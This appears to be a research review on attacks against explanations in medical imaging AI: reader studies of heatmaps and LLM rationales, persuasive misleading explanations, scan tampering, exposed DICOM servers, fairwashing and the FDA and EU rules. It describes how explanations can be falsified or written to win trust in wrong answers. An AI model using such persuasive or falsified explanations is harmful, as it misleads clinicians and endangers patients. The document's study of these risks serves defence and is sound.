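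A faster decision could still matter in an attack, because it leaves less time to notice a misplaced box. But correct boxes are useful. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes another experiment in which marking the relevant area on the X-ray improved physicians' diagnostic accuracy. Removing the marks so that attackers cannot manipulate them would also remove that benefit.

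### Fluent text beside wrong advice

Written rationales seem to be more persuasive than heatmaps. Kayser and colleagues compared the two in a chest X-ray experiment, with 20 cases for each of four conditions: no explanation, a heatmap, a generated sentence, or both. The AI's advice was right in 70% of cases.

When the AI's advice was wrong, readers who saw only a one-sentence explanation were 6.2% less accurate than those who saw only a saliency map, and 7.3% less accurate than those who saw both. The effect was largest when the sentence was clinically accurate but accompanied a wrong finding. Readers were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

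The sentences made readers more willing to agree with the AI, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. As a result, when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, readers with sentences were more accurate than those with saliency maps. Over all the cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. An attacker who can choose the cases would get the harm without the benefit.

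Showing a saliency map alongside the sentence reduced this problem. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, readers who saw both were 7.1% more accurate than those who saw only the sentence, and also did better than with no explanation. The map may have helped them check the sentence, but one attacker could falsify both.

### The format of a language model's answer

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a more encouraging result for written reasoning. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, a model now several generations old, with its mistakes left in. The output came in one of three formats: a brief answer, a ranked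 list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than the control group by 12.2 percentage points, than those who saw the brief answer by 7.2 points, and than those who saw the list by 9.7 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians recognise and correct the model's errors.

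Their data on how often radiologists adopted the model's diagnosis only partly support this. For the ranked list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis on it.

| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
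| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses far more often with the ranked list than with step-by-step reasoning. But they adopted them about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with the brief answer (30.6%), which contained little or no explanation, so the reasoning did not help them reject more of the model's errors.

Better advice explains at least part of the improvement. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave a brief answer, a difference of one case in 20. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in an analysis limited to cases where the model's output was equally right or equally wrong in every format. The advantage remained, however, in an analysis that adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. With only 23 to 30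 radiologists in each group, the experiment is too small to show which analysis is better.

The two columns for right diagnoses are the most relevant to prediction-preserving attacks, where the finding is correct and only the explanation is false. Radiologists who saw a flawed chain of reasoning still adopted the correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time, which suggests that they either missed the flaws or did not consider them important. With the other two formats, agreement was about 9 and 13 points lower when the explanation was wrong. These comparisons involve different cases, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

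### Explanations written to persuade

Unlike GPT-4's accidental mistakes, the misleading explanations studied in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) are deliberate. An attacker leaves a wrong answer in place and rewrites the explanation so that people trust the answer. The attacker could do this by altering a language model's instructions or by intercepting the text before it reaches the user. One scenario is a clinical decision support tool whose explanation style is set centrally.

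The researchers recruited 205 people through a US university and an online work platform. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions from a standard test for language models, each with an answer and an explanation, and rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 7. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations in 126 combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, and the researchers removed the least convincing ones, as a real attacker might.

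They define the trust miscalibration gap for question $q$ and style $s$ as

$$\Delta T(q,s)=\mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))\big]-\mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_B(q))\big],$$

where $T$ is the trust rating from user $u$, $e_A$ is the explanation of the wrong answer, and $e_B$ is an ordinary explanation of the right one. Ideally the gap would be strongly negative, because people would trust wrong answers less. A gap near zero means that they can't tell the difference.

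Participants said they based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation. In the main result, which covers only those ratings, wrong answers averaged 4.53 and right answers 4.59. When participants relied on their own knowledge, wrong answers averaged 4.47 and right answers 5.76. In an analysis of all the ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 higher. Participants could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they had almost no ability to do so when they judged an answer by its explanation.

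One of the worst results came from questions on biology, medicine and health, where participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones (mean ratings of 5.10 and 4.76). Trust in wrong answers was also higher on difficult questions than on easy ones. Both patterns are consistent with people relying on the explanation when they cannot check the answer themselves.

The contribution of persuasive style is less certain. The two groups of explanations differed in whether the answer was right, so similar ratings could simply mean that the participants didn't know the subject. Comparing styles is more informative. In nearly every subject, participants trusted explanations with citations or statistics more than those without outside evidence, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy. The largest gap for any one combination was 0.91, but with 126 combinations and about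 49 ratings of wrong answers for each, that gap is probably partly due to chance.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not trained professionals. The participants also never made a decision, and nothing depended on their ratings. A radiologist can check an explanation against the scan, whereas someone answering an unfamiliar medical question has little besides the explanation. Participants with a bachelor's degree or higher lowered their trust more when the answer was wrong, which is weak evidence that clinicians would be harder to fool in their own specialty. The study supports a practical warning that citing statistics in a calm, expert tone does not make a rationale more likely to be true.

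### Why trust and decisions have to be measured separately

Participants' opinions of an explanation often differ from its effect on their work. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, people liked the written explanations best and thought the model with saliency maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all the models were equally accurate. Physicians in the Johns Hopkins experiment did not rate boxes as significantly more useful than similar cases, even though boxes made them faster and, when the advice was right, more accurate. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful despite the differences in accuracy. A hospital that chose the explanation its staff preferred could easily choose the wrong one.

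Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Their systematic review covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They counted how many studies reported a benefit, among those that had measured each outcome explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies | Benefit | Mixed | No effect | Harm |
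|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Most studies found that explanations increased trust, which the review counts as a benefit, but more trust is only desirable if the model is reliable. An explanation that made clinicians trust every finding would score well in the first row but could do serious harm in the third, which very few researchers have tested.

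The favourable counts for decisions give equal weight to every study, whether it had a handful of readers or dozens. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In some studies, improvements credited to explanations came from the AI's prediction. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain MRI scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the gain, and the further 0.8 points from the heatmaps were not statistically significant. Of the decisions that the neurosurgeons changed because of a heatmap, 31% changed for the worse.

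In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more elaborate explanations reduced understanding and diagnostic accuracy without affecting trust. In another study, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases.

The review also describes an experiment that it excluded from its main results because people, not an AI system, had designed the explanations. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details. This adds to Jabbour's result by suggesting that specialist training in reading images does not solve the problem. Training in AI may not solve it either, since Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians with such training still followed wrong advice.

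### Where explanations helped

Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistent benefits for explanations based on examples, including similar cases and counterfactuals. In one study of 16 clinicians, showing similar past cases raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians received arguments for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and made their trust depend more on whether the AI was right. The only two positive safety results in the table come from these studies. The reviewers think such explanations work because they make clinicians compare alternatives instead of passively looking at a highlighted area.

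That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In the review's strongest study of examples, the 118 participants trusted counterfactuals more than two kinds of heatmap and were more satisfied with them. However, the participants were not experts, and greater trust and satisfaction do not show that an explanation improves diagnosis. The Johns Hopkins experiment, which was larger than any study in the review, found that similar cases were less helpful than boxes when the advice was right and no better when it was wrong.

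The results may differ because people saw different kinds of examples. The Johns Hopkins physicians saw one example, chosen to support the AI's answer, which gave them no reason to consider other answers, whereas evidence for and against a diagnosis does. If this explains the difference, an attacker who could choose which past cases appear could remove the benefit by showing only cases that support the AI's answer.

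Explanations that use clinical concepts, such as whether an anatomical landmark is visible, also had some success. In a study of obstetric ultrasound, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged such explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases. Seven radiologists who used interactive explanations of this kind on prostate MRI scored lesions more accurately. In a separate study, ten other radiologists found heatmaps for the same task untrustworthy and hard to understand. The groups were small and nobody randomised radiologists between the two methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

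### Whether clinicians have faced a real attack

No published study appears to have measured what clinicians do after seeing an explanation produced by a technical attack on an imaging model. None of the safety tests that Ud Din and colleagues describe used such an explanation. In earlier experiments, radiologists who tried to spot altered scans judged the images, not the heatmaps. Fan and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which explanations crafted for a conventional model misled experts, but those experts were not reading scans.

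*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports the closest test with clinicians. They chose insulin doses for ten cases, first alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with an explanation as well. The researchers had replaced the real explanations with false ones, without telling the clinicians, by shuffling the patient's features and their supposed contributions. The recommended dose stayed the same, as the finding does in a prediction-preserving attack.

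Random shuffling is a weaker test than an attack, because an attacker would choose an explanation that looked reasonable. The researchers had experts check that none of the false items matched a rare but plausible clinical situation. Clinicians should therefore have found these explanations easier to reject than a heatmap moved from one part of a lung to another.

Nearly all the existing experiments also count only correct diagnoses, which would miss the harm from some attacks, such as the biopsy at the wrong site in the earlier example. To test for that harm, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to see the same correct finding with the original heatmap, an altered heatmap or no heatmap, and record where each clinician would take the tissue sample.

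## What has been observed in hospitals

A brief search of news reports and AI incident databases found no confirmed attack on an AI explanation in clinical use. The search did not cover recall notices or security advisories, where such a case might appear.

The closest database entries describe other problems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026) summarises a study in which neither radiologists nor AI models could reliably tell artificial X-rays from real ones. The OECD's *LLM Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare Spotlighted* (2025) covers a special report on threats to language models in radiology. The monitor classes this entry as a hazard because the entry describes no actual harm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164*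 describes an error that involved no attacker, in which Google's Med-Gemini model reportedly named a brain structure that does not exist.

One article, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, claims a confirmed attack on a hospital's imaging AI, in which an intruder altered an estimated 340 to 400 chest X-rays at an NHS trust over about six weeks so that the AI would miss disease. The article is unsigned and names neither the trust nor the vendor, and no other source appears to confirm it, so it is not good evidence that the attack happened. The alleged attack also targeted the AI's findings, not its explanations.

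### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

An attack on an explanation would become publicly known only if someone noticed the altered explanation, recognised it as tampering and reported it. Accuracy checks would miss an attack that left the findings unchanged, and a strange heatmap could look like an ordinary fault.

Hospitals do not appear to monitor AI explanations routinely, and they have no standard way to do so. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026) points out that medical imaging has no agreed definition of explainability and no agreed techniques for assessing the quality of explanations.

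A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. If each attack independently has a probability $r$ of becoming public, the probability that $n$ attacks produce no report at all is

$$(1-r)^n.$$

Nobody knows $r$, the chance that an attack is publicly reported. If it were 1%, the chance that no attack was reported would be 61% for 50 attacks, but less than 1% for 500. If it were 0.1%, that chance would be 61% even for 500 attacks. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence against very widespread attacks, but hardly any against a few dozen.

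Attacks on radiology departments in general are also poorly documented. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, says in Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) that there are no published data on successful attacks against these departments specifically. Chen also says that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, a claim that is hard to verify without those data.

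### Altered scans in a working hospital

There is better evidence that an attacker could reach the scans. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) describe how they tested a hospital's radiology network with the hospital's permission. They intercepted CT scans between the scanner and the archive, and used a scan of a medical dummy to verify that they could manipulate intercepted scans. The scans were readable even on a connection that should have encrypted them. Within ten minutes, the researchers had also obtained the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

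The company that supplied the archive software had over 2,000 installations worldwide. It told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because encryption was not common practice. But the test covered only one hospital, and others may have improved their security since 2019.

In a separate trial, Mirsky and colleagues tested whether radiologists would believe altered scans. They used a neural network to insert lung cancer into 30 CT scans and remove it from 30 others, then mixed these with 20 genuine scans. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed all 80 without knowing about the alterations. The researchers then told them about the attack and asked them to find the false and missing cancers in 20 more scans. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

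| Alteration | Radiologists unaware of the attack | Radiologists warned about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer inserted | 99.2% | 70% |
| Cancer removed | 95.8% | 90% |

The rates vary within the paper. Counted by patient, the radiologists found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with inserted tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of scans with tumours removed. The second trial included only five scans with each kind of alteration, so its percentages are rough. The warning seems to have helped with inserted tumours, but there is little sign it helped with removed ones.

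The researchers also tested a prize-winning AI model for lung cancer screening. They describe it as completely fooled, but their table shows that it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours they had tried to remove from the scans.

Radiologists who knew about the attack sometimes mistook real cancers for fake ones and had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues therefore think most such attacks might go unreported.

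Radiologists can sometimes tell that an image has been forged. HealthExec's *AI could alter images, trick radiologists into misdiagnosing cancer patients* describes an experiment by Anton Becker and colleagues in which three radiologists read altered mammograms. At low resolution, the radiologists could not tell which images were altered, but the alterations did not impair their performance. At higher resolution, they detected fewer cancers in the altered images but could tell that those images had been changed.

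None of these trials included a heatmap. If a hospital's AI software sends heatmaps over the same unencrypted network as the scans, an intruder could presumably alter the heatmaps too, but Mirsky and colleagues did not test this.

### Imaging servers exposed to the internet

Hospitals exchange scans using DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), an international standard that supports encryption and authentication but does not require them. Several teams have counted the DICOM systems that anyone can reach over the internet:

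| Survey | Date | Systems found |
|---|---|---|
| Mirsky and colleagues | 2019 or earlier | 1,849 |
| Brüggemann and colleagues | October 2025 | 1,780 with authentication flaws |
| TrendAI | November to December 2025 | 3,627 |
| Yaben and colleagues | January 2026 | 3,979 |

These figures do not show a trend, because the surveys used different methods. The most careful count is in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026), which excluded false positives, including decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers. This reduced the apparent total by 39%. TrendAI sells security products, but the count in its report, *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, is close to that of Yaben, Elzer and colleagues.

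All 3,979 systems in Yaben and colleagues' survey lacked encryption and accepted connections without authentication. The researchers found that 1,551 of them had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. About half showed no evidence of maintenance over five months, and contacting the people responsible led to only a modest improvement.

For ethical reasons, the researchers checked only whether a system would accept a connection, and did not open any patient records. The survey therefore does not show how many systems held real patients' scans, how many would have let a stranger alter them, or how many supplied images to AI software.

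Decoy servers provide some evidence of what visitors want. Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, ran a decoy server for nine months and recorded 3,425 DICOM requests. About 87% only checked that the server was working, and 12% searched for records. Some requests came from services that catalogue devices on the internet.

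Yaben and colleagues also found that most visitors to their decoy checked the connection and did nothing else. They suspect that sophisticated attackers recognised the decoy and left, but many visitors may have been cataloguing servers. The logs are better evidence that visitors wanted to find medical images than that they wanted to change them.

### What recent intrusions have done

The intrusions that reach the news mostly disrupt care. Healthcare in Europe cites at least 289 cybersecurity incidents at EU healthcare providers in 2024, and 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025. In October 2026, the University of New Mexico Health System sent ambulances to other hospitals and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics because of a cybersecurity incident, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to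 Divert Patients* (2026).

Hospital outages sometimes affect imaging systems. DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri's Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026) reports an outage that disrupted patient records, image transfers and the routing of emergency patients. A criminal group claimed responsibility, but the hospital had not confirmed that ransomware was the cause.

These cases show that intruders can get into hospital systems, but they are a biased sample of what intruders do there. A ransomware group has to announce itself to get paid, while someone who altered a scan or heatmap would have good reason to stay hidden.

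### How many products and clinicians use explanations

Another possible reason for the lack of reported attacks is that there are few explanations to target. Products with no explanation were the largest group in McNamara and colleagues' survey of FDA-cleared products, and most of the others showed only a location. Ud Din and colleagues say that clinical adoption of explainable AI remains limited. Only 12 of the 51 studies they reviewed appeared in journals aimed mainly at practising clinicians.

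It is less clear whether manufacturers test the explanations they do provide. McNamara and colleagues based their survey mainly on the public summaries that accompany FDA clearances. They recorded the type of explanation each product offered, but not whether the manufacturer had validated it. For triage products, the main study the FDA requires tests the AI's performance without a clinician. The survey ends in October 2023, so it does not cover newer products such as those that generate written reports.

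Even when a product shows a heatmap, clinicians may not look at it. A prospective study could record how often they open it, how long they look and whether they then change their reading of the scan. It is unclear whether anyone has measured this in a hospital deployment.

UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust, describes an NHS trial that used AI on chest X-rays and measured the time to diagnosis. When the AI had flagged an X-ray but the radiologist had not, patients with lung cancer waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, significantly longer than when both agreed. A good explanation might be most useful in such cases, because it could persuade the radiologist to look again. But waiting times alone cannot show whether anyone consulted an explanation, or whether a better one would have helped.

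### Who would bother to attack an explanation

A sceptic could argue that an intruder who can alter scans has easier ways to do harm than forging a heatmap. Encrypting the archive for ransom requires no knowledge of AI. Inserting a fake tumour into a scan can mislead both the radiologist and the AI without tampering with the heatmap.

The motives that researchers list mostly support the sceptic, because an attacker acting on them would need a false finding but not a false explanation. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that an attacker might give a political candidate a false cancer diagnosis, or alter a few scans and demand payment to reveal which ones. The second attack could be especially expensive if the altered scans were in a model's training data. A speaker quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* said that a hospital would have to retrain and revalidate the model,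 not just remove the scans.

Patients may also have reasons to alter their own scans. Mirsky and colleagues describe a claimant who adds a small brain haemorrhage or spinal fracture to support an insurance claim. A claimant who submits the images personally does not need to break into a hospital. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) add in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* that someone might exaggerate a fracture to get treatment sooner.

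This answers the objection about access, but the claimant does not always have a reason to attack the explanation. If the forged injury is visible, a faithful heatmap already supports the claim. Attacking the explanation becomes useful when the claimant has changed the AI's finding by altering the scan imperceptibly, and the insurer checks the heatmap without having a radiologist examine the scan. It is not known how often insurers check claims this way.

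The sceptic's argument is weakest against a supplier facing an audit. The supplier wants its product to keep working normally, so it could not use ransomware or false tumours in place of fairwashing, which here means choosing a flattering explanation for its own product. It still has little to gain unless the auditor relies on explanations, and the brief search found no confirmed case of fairwashing by an imaging company. But fairwashing would not cause an outage or a data breach, so hospital security staff would have no intrusion to report.

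## What regulators ask of explanations

The main laws on medical AI in the United States and the European Union do not expressly require manufacturers to show that an explanation is faithful or resistant to tampering. Other duties, such as those on cybersecurity and misleading claims, could still apply to a false explanation. The clearest legal requirement for accurate explanations is in consumer credit law, under which lenders must give reasons when they refuse an application.

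Much of US policy on medical AI consists of FDA guidance, which, unlike statutes and regulations, does not bind companies. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that "should" in agency guidance means "suggested or recommended, but not required".

### Software that a clinician can check

The FDA issued that guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. It explains which decision-support software US law does not count as a medical device. To be excluded, software has to meet all four criteria in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Criteria 2 and 3 limit it to handling medical information and supporting health professionals' decisions. Criteria 1 and 4 matter more here because they concern images and explanations.

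Under Criterion 1, software does not qualify for the exemption if it is intended "to acquire, process, or analyze a medical image". The FDA counts X-rays and CT, MRI and ultrasound scans as medical images, along with images used in pathology and dermatology. Analysis includes measuring a nodule or identifying an abnormal structure. A network that detects pneumonia on a chest radiograph is therefore a device, no matter how well it explains its findings.

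Criterion 4 matters for software that does not analyse images, such as a program that suggests treatments based on a patient's diagnosis and laboratory results. To meet it, the developer must intend the software to let a professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" rather than rely primarily on them.

For software to meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient". Only a faithful explanation can show them this, but the recommendations include no test of faithfulness. They mention usability testing, which can show whether clinicians understand an explanation but not whether it is true.

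The FDA bases this approach partly on automation bias. It does not accept software for urgent decisions under Criterion 4, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the agency cites only a single aerospace paper from 2004 to support its concern. Newer evidence supports the concern, including the mammography experiment in which even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions.

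There is less support for the idea that clinicians will catch errors if they can see the basis for a recommendation. In the University of Michigan experiment, accurate heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model. That experiment used chest radiographs, so it is only indirect evidence about software that doesn't analyse images.

Another law firm, Covington, calls the early January version "silent on AI" and notes that it does not explain how AI products could meet the criteria. The later version mentions AI as one of the methods a developer might describe, but leaves open whether a rationale that a language model writes after reaching its answer counts as the basis for that answer.

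This question could arise in radiology even though software that analyses images is always a device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, gives the example of software that drafts a summary with a specific diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if it relies on accepted sources, a professional finalises the text, and it meets the other criteria. If the software also analyses the image, the FDA will regulate it as a device.

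The exemption gives developers a commercial reason to present their software's reasoning as easy to review. An honest developer might use simple, documented rules, but another could add a convincing rationale to a model whose actual reasoning nobody can follow. The FDA's recommendations would not clearly distinguish between these two approaches.

### What the FDA recommends for AI devices

Software that analyses scans goes through the ordinary system for medical devices. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance testing,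 but does not necessarily establish whether either device's heatmap is faithful.

In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles encourage manufacturers to tell users about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic when that information is available. They define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. A plausible but unfaithful heatmap could do well by this definition, because a false explanation can still be easy to understand.

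The FDA came closer to addressing the problem in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The agency acknowledges there that explanation tools and visualisations can mislead users, and recommends that manufacturers validate them through appropriate testing. This is probably the most relevant recommendation in US policy on medical AI, but it lets manufacturers choose the test. They could test whether clinicians understand a heatmap without checking whether the network used the highlighted area.

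MedTech Dive (2026) reports that the draft also covers monitoring after a product goes on sale, because models can become less accurate over time. Monitoring accuracy alone would miss a change that affected only the explanations.

The FDA has been slow to finalise the guidance. The final version was only a second-tier priority in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a list from the agency's device centre. On 2 October, when the guidance had been a draft for 21 months, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had made the final version a top priority for the next 12 months. The guidance would not be binding even once finalised.

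A software update could also change a device's explanations without regulatory review. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a significant change to a device, but a 2022 law lets it agree on a plan for certain changes with the FDA in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plan includes performance requirements for the updated device. If these cover only diagnostic accuracy, the manufacturer could release a retrained network that is just as accurate but produces very different heatmaps, without another review. The tests on chest radiographs showed that retraining can change some heatmaps greatly, even without an attacker.

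Regulation of written rationales is at an earlier stage. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper is a consultation and creates no duties for manufacturers.

### When the EU's rules apply to medical devices

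The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is binding, but most of its rules for medical devices do not yet apply. It imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI products, or safety components of products, that need an independent assessment under certain EU product laws.

One of those laws is the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, under which software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that checks products before sale. Most AI software for reading scans will therefore count as high-risk.

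The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates that matter most for medical imaging and credit are now:

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited uses of AI and a duty to promote staff knowledge of AI |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments, including a weaker duty on staff knowledge |
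| 2 August 2027 | The Commission's deadline for specifying where product laws can limit AI Act duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products covered by Annex I, including medical devices |

Hospitals that use AI already have a legal duty concerning their staff's knowledge of it. This duty could help clinicians understand heatmaps, but the amended law only requires hospitals to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" and doesn't require them to guarantee any level of knowledge.

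Older products may remain exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. If a manufacturer lawfully puts a model of scanner software on the market before August 2028, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A public hospital's legal status may determine whether this deadline applies to it.

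The amendments also let the Commission limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for particular products if another EU law provides equivalent protection. This could affect the rules on transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity for medical devices before they take effect. Overall protection may not fall, but the Medical Device Regulation has no specific rule on explaining an AI model's output, so the Commission would have difficulty finding an equivalent for that part of Article 13.

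The European Union moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly, but left medical devices where they were. The organisations that assess medical devices will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the existing device assessment, so a manufacturer might have to answer questions about its heatmaps during that assessment.

### What the AI Act requires of explanations

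Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must be correct and complete. They must describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly oblige a manufacturer to provide a heatmap.

If a manufacturer does provide an explanation, a notified body could reasonably argue that users cannot interpret a finding properly when the explanation is false. The manufacturer could reply that the article covers the information users need and sets no standard for the accuracy of heatmaps. The technical standards may settle this by specifying how manufacturers can show compliance.

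Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available, and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. But awareness is weak protection against an explanation that looks right. In the CT experiment, radiologists who knew about the attack still missed most of the cancers the researchers had removed.

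Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The organisation that used the system must give them "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and explain the main elements of the decision.

This right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so a patient does not gain it merely because a hospital used an AI device to read a scan. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but it is less clear whether software that reorders a radiologist's worklist counts as one.

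Even where the right to an explanation applies, it concerns the AI's role in the decision, which a hospital could describe without a heatmap. A heatmap alone would not be enough, because it does not show how much weight the doctor gave the AI's finding.

The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, and it is unclear how far anyone can use the right before then.

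### Which attacks the rules cover

US law already sets cybersecurity requirements for medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattacks. Manufacturers must have processes that provide "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure", according to the statute as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, and must plan how to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale. The statute does not mention explanations, but an intruder replacing a heatmap on its way to the reading workstation is plainly a cybersecurity problem.

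The FDA's 2026 cybersecurity guidance recommends ways to meet this duty. *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), an article by three lawyers, lists the main ones, including authentication, encryption, activity logs and threat modelling. These measures could make stored or transmitted heatmaps much harder to attack. They would help less against a supplier that falsifies its own explanations, because the supplier controls the safeguards.

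The rules differ in how specifically they address attacks on AI:

| Text | Legal force | AI threats named |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 transparency principles | Not binding | None; they cover communication with users |
| January 2025 draft on AI devices | Not binding, still a draft in October 2026 | Data poisoning, model inversion and theft, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift |
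| 2026 cybersecurity guidance | Not binding | None in Bloomberg Government's summary |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, for medical devices from August 2028 | Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws |

None of the listed threats is specifically an attack on explanations, but some overlap with such attacks. Protection against model inversion or confidentiality attacks could stop an attacker from using heatmaps to extract patients' data, and protection against poisoning could prevent some backdoors that falsify heatmaps.

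Prediction-preserving attacks are harder to fit into these categories. In Article 15, adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake". If an attacker moves the heatmap but leaves a correct diagnosis of pneumonia unchanged, the model's prediction is still correct. A regulator could instead rely on the article's general duty to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's outputs, because a heatmap is arguably an output.

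The phrase "unauthorised third parties" covers a hacker but not a manufacturer that falsifies the explanations of its own product. The European Union's 2026 amendments use similar language, listing "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" and lack of transparency as separate risks. Fairwashing has elements of both risks, because the supplier itself makes the system less transparent while appearing to explain it.

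The amendments also allow products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Devices under the Medical Device Regulation cannot use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover them.

### Laws against misleading claims

Regulators could use more general laws against a dishonest supplier. In the United States, a device is illegally misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading. Article 7 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation prohibits manufacturers from misleading users by claiming that a device has functions or properties it lacks. A company that advertised a heatmap as showing the basis for each diagnosis, knowing that it did not, could violate either law.

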